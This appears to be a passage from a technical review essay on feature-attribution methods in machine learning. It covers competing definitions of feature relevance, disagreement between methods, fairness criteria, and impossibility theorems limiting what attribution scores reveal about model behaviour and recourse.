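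On larger XAI-TRIS images, Gjølbye and colleagues found that in the nonlinear tasks, PatternLocal came closer to the true shapes than the other explanation methods. But when the shapes could appear anywhere against blurred noise, it did no better than two simple edge detectors, which don't use the model, and sometimes did worse. The edge detectors lost this advantage on brain scans with artificial lesions, where the outlines are softer. The researchers tuned every method's settings against the true answer on separate images. This made the comparison fair, but someone explaining a real model has no true answer to tune against.

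PatternLocal also needs training data that resemble the input. A given pixel must mean roughly the same thing from one image to the next, as it does in brain scans taken from a standard angle but not in holiday photographs. Gjølbye and colleagues advise readers to treat the resulting maps as suggestive.

### Interactions, and what the data cannot settle

The three-feature example also raises a problem for the statistical association property. PatternLocal gives X1 and X2 credit, as most people would want. But s1 and s2 are each as likely to be positive as negative, so neither X1 nor X2 alone gives any information about the sign of s1·s2. Taken literally, the property requires zero credit for all three features. It also requires zero credit for each sensor, even though the sensors together fully determine the result. In one XAI-TRIS task, the class depends on whether two shapes have the same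 sign. If both signs are equally common for each shape, no single pixel has a marginal association with the class, but the benchmark counts the shapes' pixels as the right answer.

Scientists hope explanations will uncover unknown interactions between genes, as Haufe and colleagues mention, but a strict reading of their property would rule out the genes that have an effect only in combination.

Letting a feature count whenever it belongs to a set that is jointly informative about Y would not repair the property. X1 and X2 in the noisy example form such a set, so the suppressor would count again. Sensors and suppressors both have no association with Y by themselves and become informative once another feature is known.

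The difference between them is causal. Martin and Haufe (2026) argue in *cc-Shapley* that measuring the importance of several features together requires knowing how the data came about, not just the data. They propose a version of Shapley values that considers each feature while the others are set by intervention instead of observed. If an experimenter sets X1 to 0.5 in the noisy example, X1 no longer depends on Y or on the noise, so X2 reveals nothing about Y. But if she sets one of the machine's sensors to "on", the other sensor still determines whether the machine passes.

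This gives the desired answer in both cases. On synthetic and real datasets, Martin and Haufe found that some associations disappeared or changed sign under their version. But the method requires the user to know the causal structure of the data, which the biologist hoped the explanation would help her find.

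## When the definitions agree and when they conflict

A suppressor is relevant under some definitions and irrelevant under others. Some researchers would settle such conflicts by using one definition for every purpose. Haufe and colleagues insist on association with the outcome, Létoffé and colleagues on guarantees, and Rozenfeld on marginal averaging.

Raskutti and colleagues argue in their preprint that no definition is universally correct, because "relevant" covers a family of questions. On this view, the claim that a feature is irrelevant is incomplete without a stated null condition. Sarpong and Commey similarly think that when two attribution methods conflict, asking which is correct is usually ill-posed, since the answer depends on which axioms one prefers.

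The arguments for a single definition are convincing for particular users, such as the biologist looking for causes or someone protecting a prediction against tampering, but they don't show that other users are asking the wrong question. More facts wouldn't settle the matter either, because the definitions conflict even for the fire alarm, whose whole function we know.

### Five null conditions

Raskutti and colleagues work mainly with five null conditions. A feature is functionally irrelevant if the output never depends on it, marginally irrelevant if it is independent of Y, and causally irrelevant if setting it to different values does not change the distribution of Y. It is conditionally irrelevant if it adds no information about Y once all the other features are known, and predictively irrelevant if removing it does not raise the lowest error achievable within a chosen class of models.

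The causal condition can differ sharply from the marginal one. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill. With or without a certain drug, 40% of these patients and 10% of the others die. Doctors give the drug to 80% of the severely ill and 20% of the others. The death rate is then 34% among patients who got the drug and 16% among those who didn't, although the drug has no effect on deaths.

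### Assumptions that make the conditions agree

If the doctors tossed a coin to decide who got the drug, the death rate would be 25% in both groups. Random assignment makes the patients who get the drug comparable to those who don't, so any difference in their outcomes must come from the drug. Raskutti and colleagues prove that the marginal and causal conditions always agree under randomisation, as long as every value being compared occurs. Most training datasets contain no random assignment.

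The predictive and conditional conditions agree if the class of models is rich enough and the loss is strictly proper, which means that a forecaster minimises it on average only by stating the true probabilities. They can disagree if either requirement fails. For example, let X1 be uniform between −1 and 1, let X2 = X1², and let Y = X2. X1 determines Y, so X2 is conditionally irrelevant. But the best linear model without X2 predicts the constant 1/3, with an average squared error of 4/45, while a linear model with X2 makes no errors. X2 is therefore relevant to prediction with linear models, though it would not be if the class included x1².

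To see why the loss matters, suppose X is a fair coin. If X = 0 then Y = 0, and if X = 1 then Y is −1 or +1 with equal probability. The average of Y is 0 in both cases, so a model that minimises squared error predicts 0 and gains nothing from X. Yet learning X reduces the uncertainty about Y from 1.5 bits to 0.5. A loss that scores the whole predicted distribution would detect this. (When Y is only ever 0 or 1, its average determines its distribution, so squared error is enough.)

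The functional and conditional definitions agree when the outcome has no noise, so that Y = f(X) exactly, and the other features don't determine feature j, given some technical conditions on f and the data. Feature j can then vary while we hold the other features fixed, and any effect it has on f shows up as a change in Y. The definitions can disagree when the other features do determine feature j. In the example of the two copied columns with f = (x1 + x2)/2, the function depends on both columns, but neither adds information about Y once we know the other.

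Noise-free outcomes are a strong assumption, since the model would have to be right every time. Even then, the agreement holds only for inputs that the data source produces. If x2 always lies within 0.01 of x1 in the data, a model can ignore x2 inside that band and depend on it everywhere else.

Independence between the features gives a weaker result. If feature j is independent of the others and conditionally irrelevant, it is also marginally irrelevant. The reverse fails for the machine that passes inspection when its two sensors agree. With each sensor independently on half the time, one tells us about the result only if we know the other. (The preprint's first example of this kind doesn't work, because it sets Y = X1 and then asks what X2 adds once X1 is known, which is nothing.)

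The table applies the conditions to six features, assuming in each case that the model predicts as well as it can.

| Feature | Functional | Marginal | Conditional | Predictive | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the column that causes Y, where f averages the two | relevant | relevant | – | – | – |
| A smoke detector that rings the alarm through a control box, where f reads only the box | – | relevant | – | – | relevant |
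| The square of the column that causes Y, with linear models | relevant | relevant | – | relevant | – |
| The useless drug, where f reads only the severity of the illness | – | relevant | – | – | – |
| One of the two sensors | relevant | – | relevant | relevant | – |
| A suppressor | relevant | – | relevant | relevant | – |

A scientist looking for causes shouldn't keep only conditionally relevant features, because that would exclude the smoke detector. Triggering the detector would make the alarm ring, but once we know the state of the control box, the detector's state adds no information about the alarm. Burk and colleagues likewise warn that feature importance does not imply a causal effect.

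The last two rows are identical, so none of the five conditions can distinguish a suppressor from a sensor. A single sensor counts as causally irrelevant because setting it to "on" does not change the machine's even chance of passing. The causal difference between a suppressor and a sensor appears only when one considers two features together. Raskutti and colleagues mention extending their framework to sets of features, and this case suggests that the extension is necessary.

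### The aim of a method and the meaning of its zeros

A method intended to test for a null condition can return zero even when that condition does not hold. For example, if X is normally distributed with mean 0 and Y = X², their correlation is zero even though X determines Y. Mutual information, the number of bits that one variable carries about another, is zero only when the two are independent.

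Raskutti and colleagues classify methods by the condition they target and by what a score of zero guarantees. The table distinguishes two guarantees, both of which assume unlimited data and exact calculation.

| Method | Condition it aims at | Does every irrelevant feature get zero? | Is every feature with zero irrelevant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with Y | marginal | yes | no |
| Mutual information with Y | marginal | yes | yes |
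| Leave-one-out, with the best models in the class | predictive | yes | yes |
| Shapley shares of the best achievable accuracy | predictive | no | yes |
| MinShap | predictive | yes | no |
| Partial dependence | functional | yes | no |
| Integrated Gradients | functional | yes | no |

Shapley shares of accuracy can give credit to a feature that could be dropped without losing accuracy. For example, two copies of the outcome get ¼ each, although either one would be enough. Adding a feature never lowers the best achievable accuracy, so none of the contributions in the average is negative. A share of zero therefore means that no set of the other features predicts better with this feature added, which is a stronger claim than predictive irrelevance.

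MinShap, a recent method that Raskutti helped to develop, replaces the average contribution with the smallest one. Each copied column then gets zero, as the predictive condition requires. Each of the two sensors also gets zero, even though the prediction needs both, because a sensor adds nothing to an empty set. The method's guarantee assumes that a feature that adds nothing to a small set also adds nothing to larger ones, but interactions violate this assumption.

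A partial dependence plot shows the average output as one feature varies and the others take values from the data. If f = x1x2, the features are independent, and x2 has mean zero, the plot for x1 is flat even though f depends on x1.

Causal Shapley values define v(S) by intervening on the features in S. Under the preprint's lemma as printed, a feature gets a value of zero if intervening on it alone leaves the expected output unchanged. This claims too much, and the sensors are a counterexample. With both on, setting one sensor leaves the expected output at ½, but setting it after the other raises the output from ½ to 1, so its causal Shapley value is ¼. The proof assumes that the feature has no effect when added to *any* set of the other features, and the result is correct under that assumption.

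### Ten simulated mechanisms

Raskutti and colleagues tested these distinctions on ten artificial mechanisms for generating data. Each had 18 features, of which 12 were pure noise and six had a designed role, such as being a copy, a link in a causal chain or part of a pair that mattered only in combination. For each mechanism, they generated seven datasets at each of three sizes (50, 500 and 5,000 cases). They generally gave methods that explain a fixed model the true function, so errors in learning it couldn't affect those methods' scores. They measured what share of its total importance each method assigned to features irrelevant under each null condition.

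The methods differed most clearly when features depended on each other. When each relevant feature had a closely correlated proxy that played no part in the outcome, scoring features by correlation gave the proxies importance. The knockoff method compares each feature with an artificial counterpart that has the same correlations but no link of its own to the outcome. It reduced the proxies' scores to zero, and did so better with more data. When the function averaged two near-copies, Integrated Gradients and permutation importance gave both high scores. Leave-one-out importance gave all six designed features scores so low that they were hard to tell from the noise.

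In the causal chains, only the last link affected the outcome directly. SAGE, which uses Shapley's formula to divide a model's accuracy among its features, also gave credit to the earlier links because they help predict the outcome when the later ones are missing. That might be useful for finding places to intervene, but not for shortening a questionnaire.

A different problem arose when features mattered only in pairs. Leave-one-out importance should in principle have detected these features, but the fitted models failed to learn the interactions, so the score missed features that met its own definition of relevance. MinShap gave every feature in these datasets a score of zero, for the reason shown in the example of the two sensors.

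A few of the study's labels are questionable. It labels the sensor-like features causally relevant, which contradicts its own definition. It also labels near-copies conditionally irrelevant, although any copy that isn't exact adds a little information. These labels affect some comparisons but not the scores.

The researchers also applied twelve methods to 461 breast tumours, using a model that predicted the type of cancer from 300 molecular measurements. Integrated Gradients gave high importance to the protein beta-catenin because the predicted probability changed steeply with its level, but knockoffs gave no evidence that it added anything to the other measurements. For one microRNA, the reverse was true. A laboratory that could fund only one follow-up experiment could therefore choose a different molecule depending on which method it used.

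### Fairness criteria as null conditions

A fairness rule often amounts to a demand that some protected attribute A, such as sex, be irrelevant. Raskutti and colleagues match several well-known criteria to null conditions, usually with the model's prediction Ŷ in place of the outcome:

| Criterion | What must hold | Kind of condition |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | A and Ŷ are independent | marginal |
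| Equalised odds | A and Ŷ are independent among people with the same true outcome Y | conditional on Y |
| Equality of opportunity | the same, but only among people with the favourable outcome | conditional on Y |
| Proxy fairness | a feature reveals nothing about A beyond what the other features reveal | conditional, with A as the outcome |
| Individual fairness | similar people get similar predictions | local functional |
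| Counterfactual fairness | intervening on A leaves Ŷ's distribution unchanged | causal |

Suppose that 60 of 100 applicants in one group would repay a loan and 30 of 100 in another. A bank that predicted repayment perfectly would approve 60 applicants from the first group and 30 from the second. This satisfies equalised odds, because everyone who would repay gets a loan and nobody else does, but it violates demographic parity. The bank could approve equal numbers only by refusing people who would repay or lending to people who wouldn't, and measuring the "importance" of sex more accurately would not resolve this conflict.

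The match is looser for some criteria than for others. Individual fairness concerns similarity in every respect, not only the protected attribute. Counterfactual fairness, as defined in 2017, compares the model's actual and counterfactual predictions for the same individual, whereas the distribution of predictions can stay the same even when individual predictions change, as long as the changes balance out. The proxy condition can also miss proxies when two columns both reveal an applicant's sex. Neither reveals anything beyond the other, so testing them one at a time would flag neither.

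### How often methods disagree, and how people choose

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. To compare explanations, the data scientists looked at which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction. They seldom compared the raw numbers, which they knew were on different scales.

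The researchers turned these concerns into six measures and applied them to six methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on four datasets. For a model that sorted news stories by topic, they compared the 11 words each method ranked highest. Most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time. For images, agreement depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when the features were whole regions of the picture, but two gradient-based methods had a correlation of 0.001 when the features were single pixels.

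Some of this disagreement is to be expected because the methods measure different things. On the tabular datasets, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered inputs, and Integrated Gradients consistently agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input. Methods from different pairs consistently disagreed. The first pair measures how steep the function is near the input, while the second also accounts for how far each feature is from a baseline. Heuss and colleagues attribute the general confusion about such conflicts to methods being based on different, unstated notions of importance.

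Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, work out where the differences come from for a broad family of methods. Their example is

f = 3x1x2 + x3 + 2x4,

where x1 and x2 are independent with mean zero and x4 tends to be higher when x3 is. At x1 = x2 = 1, the interaction gives x1 a score of 0 if we consider x1 by itself, 3 if we add it after all the other features, and 1.5 under Shapley's formula. For x4 there is no interaction, but conditioning gives it some of x3's credit and marginal averaging does not. They prove that if two methods fill in missing features in the same way, interactions account for the whole difference between their scores. If the methods instead differ only in how they fill in missing features, the difference comes from dependence between features.

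GRANITE therefore splits the data into regions where these effects are small. Among cases with x2 = 1, all three scores for x1 equal 3x1. This is a sensible way to find simple explanations, but it partly changes what the scores explain. Within the region, x2 never varies, so it gets no credit, and the user has to learn its role from the region's description.

*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) points out that settings within one method, such as the baseline, can also cause disagreement. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) notes that methods can agree and all be wrong. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way for developers to control how much explanations disagree during model training. Agreement produced by this training is no evidence that users have chosen the right definition.

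Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations for a model that rated criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. When the explanations disagreed, the participants chose KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, 66.7% of the time, and the gradient multiplied by the input only 7%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition, and 23% cited the habit of using LIME or SHAP for tables. None of these three main reasons concerns what the user wanted to know. Choosing by intuition is especially risky when checking a model, because a correct explanation will look wrong if the model relies on an absurd rule, such as one based on the word "Posting".

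People often cite the paper's finding that 86% of respondents either resolved disagreements by arbitrary rules or didn't know how to resolve them. That is 12 out of 14 people, so it is weak evidence about practitioners in general.

### The danger of a convenient definition

If several definitions are legitimate, a bank accused of discrimination can look for one under which sex is irrelevant. It might delete the column for sex, keep other columns that reveal it, and truthfully say that its model doesn't depend on sex. This is a serious objection to accepting several definitions, since the study by Krishna and colleagues suggests that people already choose explanations partly by taste.

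Stating the null condition helps because it shows how little the bank has claimed. If a customer asks whether women with the same finances get fewer loans, the bank doesn't answer her by saying that the output stays the same when it changes the entry for sex. A single compulsory definition wouldn't necessarily protect her better. Banks could use proxies for sex if the law only prohibited functions whose output changes with that entry, and if the law only required equal approval rates, a bank could choose carefully among the men and approve women at random.

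When definitions conflict, it matters who chooses between them and when. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) recommends that researchers choose a method by the kind of association they want to study. In its example, a data scientist who wants to know what drives bicycle rentals finds that different methods rank the same leading features differently. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind attributions. But a bank could calculate importance in five ways, pick the most flattering result, and still fill in the checklist honestly for that one. To prevent this, a regulator or the people affected would have to set the question before the bank sees any scores.

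Even then, the bank could choose among models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same predictions across 20 datasets, and found that 76.8% of the pairs differed on at least one of the three most important features. On census data, sex could be among the top three for a logistic regression but not for a model built from decision trees, even though both made the same prediction. Both explanations may be correct, since two functions can reach the same answer in different ways. But an auditor who sees only the model the bank deployed won't know that an equally good alternative would have ranked sex among its most important features.

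## What relevance scores can prove about a model's behaviour

An auditor may have the right model and scores calculated under a definition she accepts, but she still has to draw conclusions from those scores. For example, she may want to know whether a customer's predicted risk would rise if his debts grew slightly. A large positive score for debts seems to show that it would.

A relevance score from a complete method may not show whether increasing a feature raises or lowers the output, even when the model has only one feature, t. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1/2. The models f(t) = t and f(t) = 3t − 4t² both return 0 at the baseline and 1/2 at the input. A complete method must attribute this whole difference to t, so t scores 1/2 under either model. But at t = 1/2 the first model has slope 1 and the second has slope 3 − 8t = −1, so a slight increase in t raises the first output and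 lowers the second. The plain gradient, which isn't complete, differs between the two models.

### The score as evidence in a test

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) turns this problem into a hypothesis test. The paper argues that understanding a black box is not well defined without a concrete task, so it starts with two competing claims about how the output changes with feature j near the input x. The null hypothesis might be that the output is constant in feature j near x, and the alternative that it varies significantly. A test is any rule that maps the scores to a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis.

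Specificity is the probability that the test keeps the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the test rejects it when it is false. The user doesn't know which model she has, so each rate is the lowest value over all the models that meet its condition. Someone who ignores the relevance scores and rejects with probability p has a specificity of 1 − p and a sensitivity of p. These always add up to 1, so a test whose rates add up to 1 or less is no better than random guessing.

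In the one-feature case, let the null hypothesis be that the output rises near 1/2, and the alternative that it falls. Suppose a test rejects the null hypothesis with probability p when the score is 1/2. Both f(t) = t, which rises near 1/2, and f(t) = 3t − 4t², which falls there, have this score. The test keeps the null hypothesis for the first with probability 1 − p and rejects it for the second with probability p. Its specificity is therefore at most 1 − p and its sensitivity at most p, whatever rule it uses.

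### The theorem for complete and linear methods

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the same limit applies to every test based on the scores of a complete and linear method. Linear here means only that if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, f(x) = f1(x1) + … + fd(xd), the method gives each feature the score it would get in a model consisting of its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP with marginal averaging are both complete and linear. The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models includes piecewise linear functions, which ordinary neural networks can represent if their units replace negative values with zero.

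The proof constructs models that have any chosen behaviour near x and any chosen score:

1. Pick a small interval around xj and draw a piecewise linear function fj that is flat, rising or falling there, as desired.
2. By completeness and linearity, the score of feature j is fj(xj) minus the average of fj over the baseline values.
3. Change fj outside the interval until that average gives the desired score. Nothing near x changes.
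4. Build one model that fits the null hypothesis and one that fits the alternative, both with the same scores. Any test must reject both with the same probability, so its two rates add up to at most 1.

Step 3 needs some baseline values to lie outside the interval, which is nearly always the case in practice. The functions don't have to be strange. With baseline 0 and input 1/2, each of these gives t the score shown:

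| Model | Score of t | Output between t = 0.4 and t = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| t | 1/2 | rises |
| 3t − 4t² | 1/2 | falls |
| The smaller of 1.25t and 1/2 | 1/2 | flat |
| Four times the distance from t to 1/4 | 0 | rises |
| 1/2 everywhere | 0 | flat |
| t above 0.4, with a straight line down to −100 at t = 0 | 100.5 | rises |

The top and bottom rows describe models that are identical near the input, yet one score is 201 times the other.

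Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two practical tasks. In the spurious-features task, a developer wants to know whether an image classifier relies on a watermark. A score near zero doesn't prove that the classifier ignores those pixels near a given image, because the fourth model in the table responds strongly to t even though t's score is zero. In the recourse task, a borrower wants to know whether a higher income would raise or lower her predicted probability of default, but a score of 1/2 is compatible with either direction.

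A non-zero score from Integrated Gradients still proves that f depends on the feature. The model that returns the smaller of 1.25t and 1/2 depends on t only when t is below 0.4. Both tasks concern the model's behaviour near the input, but the score is evidence about its behaviour along the path from the baseline.

The theorem does not cover SHAP with conditioning when features are correlated, because a feature can then receive credit for another feature's effect on the model's output. But the same counterexamples still apply to this method when the features are independent.

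### What happened with trained networks

The theorem shows that every test fails on some models, but not how often such models occur in practice. Trained networks might mostly behave like f(t) = t, in which case the scores would usually lead to the right conclusion about a model's behaviour, even though they could not prove it.

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore repeatedly trained networks to high accuracy on real data, computed SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores for various features, and compared the scores with the networks' actual behaviour. Their examples for the recourse task, which is to tell whether the output is increasing or decreasing in a feature, include a dataset on wine quality. Those for the spurious-features task, which is to tell whether the output is flat or varying, include the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs. In both tasks, the pairs of sensitivity and specificity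 lay close to the line that random guessing would produce. Accuracy was sometimes above 50%, but guessing can achieve that too when one answer is more common. For example, if the output rises in 80% of cases, always answering "rises" is right 80% of the time.

These results matter more for practice than the theorem does, because nobody designed the networks to produce misleading scores. This makes it hard to dismiss the counterexamples as mathematical curiosities. But the results come from particular datasets, networks and questions, and they do not give a failure rate for other models, such as a bank's credit model, which may be much smoother or simpler than an image classifier.

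### Asking the model directly

Anyone who can run the model can answer these questions without calculating scores. Evaluating the model at 0.51 is enough to distinguish t from 3t − 4t², because the first rises from 0.5 to 0.51 and the second falls from 0.5 to 0.4896. If we know that the output either rises throughout the interval or falls throughout it, one extra query shows which.

Testing for a spurious feature takes more queries, because the output may be the same at most values of the feature and different at a few. Bilodeau and colleagues assume that the output changes by at most L per unit change in the input. They show that trying enough values at random detects any variation of at least ε with probability close to 1. The test has no false positives, because a single different output proves that the model's output varies with the feature.

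We can calculate how many queries are needed. Suppose we vary feature j by up to δ in either direction, and somewhere in that interval the output differs from f(x) by at least ε. Because the output changes at a rate of at most L, it must differ from f(x) along a stretch of length at least ε/L. The interval has length 2δ, so each random query has at least an ε/(2Lδ) chance of detecting the change. (Bilodeau and colleagues give a more optimistic formula, which fails if the largest change occurs at the edge of the interval.) With L = 10, δ = 1/2 and ε = 0.1, the chance is at least 1% per query, and 459 queries have at least a 99% chance of detecting the change.

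Evenly spaced queries do better. If the gaps between them are smaller than 2ε/L, which is 0.02 here, no such change can fit between two queries, so 52 queries, including one at each end of the interval, are certain to detect it. Integrated Gradients usually needs 20 to 300 steps, so for a question about one feature, querying the model directly may take no more computation than calculating the score.

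The number of queries needed grows quickly when several features change together. Trying every combination of 52 values for just three features takes 140,608 queries. The larger difficulty is that someone with access only to inputs and outputs cannot verify L, the limit on how fast the output can change. Without such a limit, a narrow spike could always lie between the queries, so no finite number of them would prove that the model ignores a feature.

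Querying a model directly can also produce a score. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, define a feature's responsiveness as the probability that a person can reach the desired prediction by changing that feature. Alice, for instance, had 90 of the 100 points she needed for a mortgage. Suppose she could raise her income by $1,000, $2,000, or any other whole number of thousands up to $15,000, all equally likely. Six of these fifteen raises would bring her to 100 points, so the responsiveness of income is 40%. If she could raise her credit score by at most 50, which would add 5 points, the responsiveness of credit score is zero, even though it supplies 60 of her 90 points.

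Lenders in many places must give reasons for refusing a loan, and many list the features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. Cheon and colleagues found that this practice can leave consumers with "reasons without recourse", features that they cannot use to change the decision. Responsiveness addresses this problem directly, but it depends on a realistic list of the changes each person can make, and it considers only one feature at a time. For the fire alarm at (1, 1), both detectors would have a responsiveness of zero, because the alarm stops only if both change.

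### Recourse without sudden reversals

A bank's customers usually cannot query its model, so they depend on the bank's advice. People often want such advice to work and to be similar for similar people. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that no attribution method can always satisfy both requirements.

An attribution can be treated as a direction in which to change the input. Suppose a person can change her features by a distance of at most δ, and is satisfied if, for example, her score rises by at least τ. An attribution method is recourse sensitive if its attribution points towards a satisfactory change whenever one exists within distance δ. This standard is lenient because the attribution's length doesn't matter and any direction that works is acceptable. The method is robust if its attribution varies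 continuously with the input.

For almost any way of defining satisfaction in terms of the model's output before and after the change, there is a continuous model for which no method is both recourse sensitive and robust. The proof's main idea needs only one feature and f(x) = x². Suppose a person wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can move x by at most 2:

- If x is below −0.75, only a move to the left works, so the attribution must be negative.
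- If x is above 0.75, only a move to the right works, so the attribution must be positive.
- Between these values, either direction works, so the attribution may have either sign but must not be zero.

A continuous function that is negative on the left and positive on the right must equal zero somewhere between −0.75 and 0.75. At that point, it gives the person no direction, although two are available. SmoothGrad's average slope for this model is 2x, so it fails at x = 0.

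Van Erven ran into a similar problem when he tried to get a photograph accepted for a Dutch rail card. In an example based on this, a website accepts a picture if the squared difference between the average brightness of the person and of the background is large enough. If the two are equally bright, the user can increase the contrast by lightening the person or darkening the background, or by doing the reverse. None of the methods gave useful advice for one such rejected picture. LIME, told which pixels belonged to the person, gave every pixel the same large positive value, and SHAP gave them all the same barely noticeable negative one, but lightening or darkening the whole picture equally would not change the contrast. The gradient methods gave every pixel a value of zero.

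Counterfactual explanations, by contrast, always point to a change that works if one is within reach, but a small change in the input can abruptly change their advice. Suppose a model rejects everyone inside a circle. The shortest way out is straight outwards from the centre, so two people on opposite sides of the centre get opposite advice, however close together they are. Fokkema and colleagues think that a method meant for recourse should put recourse first, which seems right because a borrower would rather have advice that works than advice that resembles her neighbour's.

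They expect the conflict in most non-trivial models, since adding a squared feature to a linear model is enough to cause it. It can also occur when raising a feature never hurts. Suppose a bank accepts anyone with 10 points for income or 10 for savings, and applicants can move a distance of at most 7. Someone with 3.5 points for income and 2.5 for savings can get the loan only by raising income, and someone with the numbers reversed only by raising savings. Halfway between them, an applicant with 3 points for each can reach 10 in either one, but splitting her effort equally gets her to only about 8 in both. The advice therefore cannot shift gradually from income to savings and has to switch abruptly. The theorem does not establish how many real applicants are close enough to such a switch to be affected, which is an empirical question.

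There are several ways round the conflict, each with a price:

- **Simple models.** If the accepted inputs form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays inside it, the nearest accepted input is always unique and moves continuously with x. The counterfactual explanation is then both recourse sensitive and robust. Linear classifiers qualify, but few complex ones do.
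- **More abstract features.** An explanation could use a feature in which the model is linear. For the rail card, "increase the contrast" would be steady advice, though the user would still have to work out how to follow it.
- **Several attributions at once.** A method could return all the directions that work. With f(x) = x², people between −0.75 and 0.75 would get both. The list still gains or loses an option at those two values, but nobody's advice reverses, and close neighbours always have an option in common.

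For a single feature, Fokkema and colleagues also identified exactly which models cause the conflict. A robust and recourse-sensitive method exists if and only if one can sort everyone who has recourse into three groups, "move left", "move right" and "already satisfied", so that "move left" and "move right" do not touch and nobody told to move is exactly on the edge of the "already satisfied" group. In a linear classifier, "move right" can border "already satisfied" because the recommended move can shrink to zero as people approach the border. With f(x) = x², the sorting fails because everyone has recourse and nobody is already satisfied, so there is no gap where the advice could change direction.

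*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a machine-checked proof, claims that no ranking of collinear features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

### Models for which scores do identify behaviour

The impossibility proofs all rely on models that can behave one way near the input and another way elsewhere. If we know enough about a model to rule this out, scores can be conclusive. For a weighted sum, dividing a feature's Integrated Gradients score by the feature's difference from its baseline value gives the weight exactly. The sign of the score alone can still mislead. In the earlier credit example, income had a positive weight but scored −2 against an average applicant.

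A weaker assumption is enough to identify the direction. Suppose that as feature j rises, the output either never falls or never rises, but we don't know which. All non-zero slopes along the path then have the same sign, so the sign of a non-zero Integrated Gradients score divided by xj − x′j gives the direction. The model 3t − 4t² doesn't meet this condition, because its output rises until t = 3/8 and then falls. Even under this condition, the score doesn't show that the feature matters near the input, as the model that goes flat at 0.4 illustrates.

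Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) studied this dependence on background knowledge more generally in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They start with a class of functions that the model might be, and keep those that give the same prediction as the model at x. An explanation narrows these down to the functions that would have received the same explanation. It counts as informative if the remaining functions are less complex as a group than before. They measure this with Rademacher complexity, which is how well the best function in the group can match, on average, labels of +1 or −1 assigned by coin toss to n random inputs.

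By this standard, the gradient at x is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1. One can change such a function in a tiny neighbourhood of x to give it any gradient there, without changing its values at the n inputs. Limiting the function's steepness alone does not make the gradient informative. The gradient becomes informative if there is also a limit on how fast it can change, or if the developer certifies that it varies slowly within a stated distance of x.

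SHAP uses the model's outputs over a much wider area, but it has the same problem with decision trees of unlimited depth. Apart from the average output, the SHAP scores at x depend only on inputs that share at least one feature value with x. A deep enough tree can separate those inputs from a random sample and fit the sample in any way. If the depth has a known limit, SHAP is informative for large enough samples. Günther and colleagues also consider sums of one-feature trees, for which SHAP with marginal averaging gives each feature's exact contribution relative to its average. Even for these models, SHAP is uninformative if the depth is unlimited. For example, a customer could learn exactly how much her age of 41 added to her premium without learning anything about what an age of 42 would add.

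They conclude that unless developers vouch for a model's simplicity or an explanation's stability, "current local post-hoc explanations are meaningless", and they doubt that such explanations could satisfy the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. This goes too far. Their measure ignores facts about any single input, because a random sample will almost never include that input. If a bank truthfully tells a rejected borrower that it would accept her with an income of £45,000 and everything else unchanged, that may be all she wanted to know, even though it tells her very little about the model as a whole. Their argument is much stronger against an auditor who hopes to infer from a few explanations how a model treats everyone else.

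Scores collected over many inputs can support a general conclusion. Scientists often average each feature's absolute SHAP scores over a dataset and discard the features with small averages. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that this can discard a feature the model depends on, even when the feature's scores are exactly zero. They constructed a model for data lying on a ring, in which one feature has a SHAP score of zero at every point of the ring although the output there clearly depends on it. The scores are zero because marginal averaging also evaluates the model off the ring, where they chose its outputs to cancel the feature's effect.

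The remedy is to calculate scores off the ring as well, at every combination of values that the features take separately. They proved that a feature's SHAP score is zero at all these points exactly when the model ignores the feature on all of them. With two features, a few lines are enough to show that zero scores imply this. If the score of x1 is always zero, the Shapley formula gives

f(x1, x2) = v({2}) − v({1}) + v(∅),

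where v({1}) depends only on x1 and v({2}) only on x2. Now average both sides over x2 while holding x1 fixed. The left side becomes v({1}), and the right side becomes a constant minus v({1}). So v({1}) is itself constant, and f depends only on x2.

In practice, scores are small rather than zero, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues also proved an approximate version. They shuffle each column of the data separately, which makes the features independent, and then average the scores over the shuffled data. If the outputs of the model f lie between 0 and 1 and a feature's average absolute score is at most ε, some function that ignores the feature approximates f with a mean squared error of less than d²ε. A similar bound, with an added term for sampling error, holds for KernelSHAP, the usual way to approximate the scores. The method is easy to apply because shuffling the columns requires no change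 to the software.

But the bound is loose. A constant prediction of 1/2 has a mean squared error of at most 1/4, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(4d²), which is 0.0025 for ten features and less than 0.0003 for thirty. The error is also an average over the shuffled data, which can look nothing like the real data. Suppose the real points lie on a circle, and a model returns 1 on the right half of the circle and 0 everywhere else. Shuffled points almost never land on the circle, so the average score of the horizontal position is zero. Yet without the horizontal position, it is impossible to tell whether a real point is on the left or right half of the circle.

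## How relevance scores are tested

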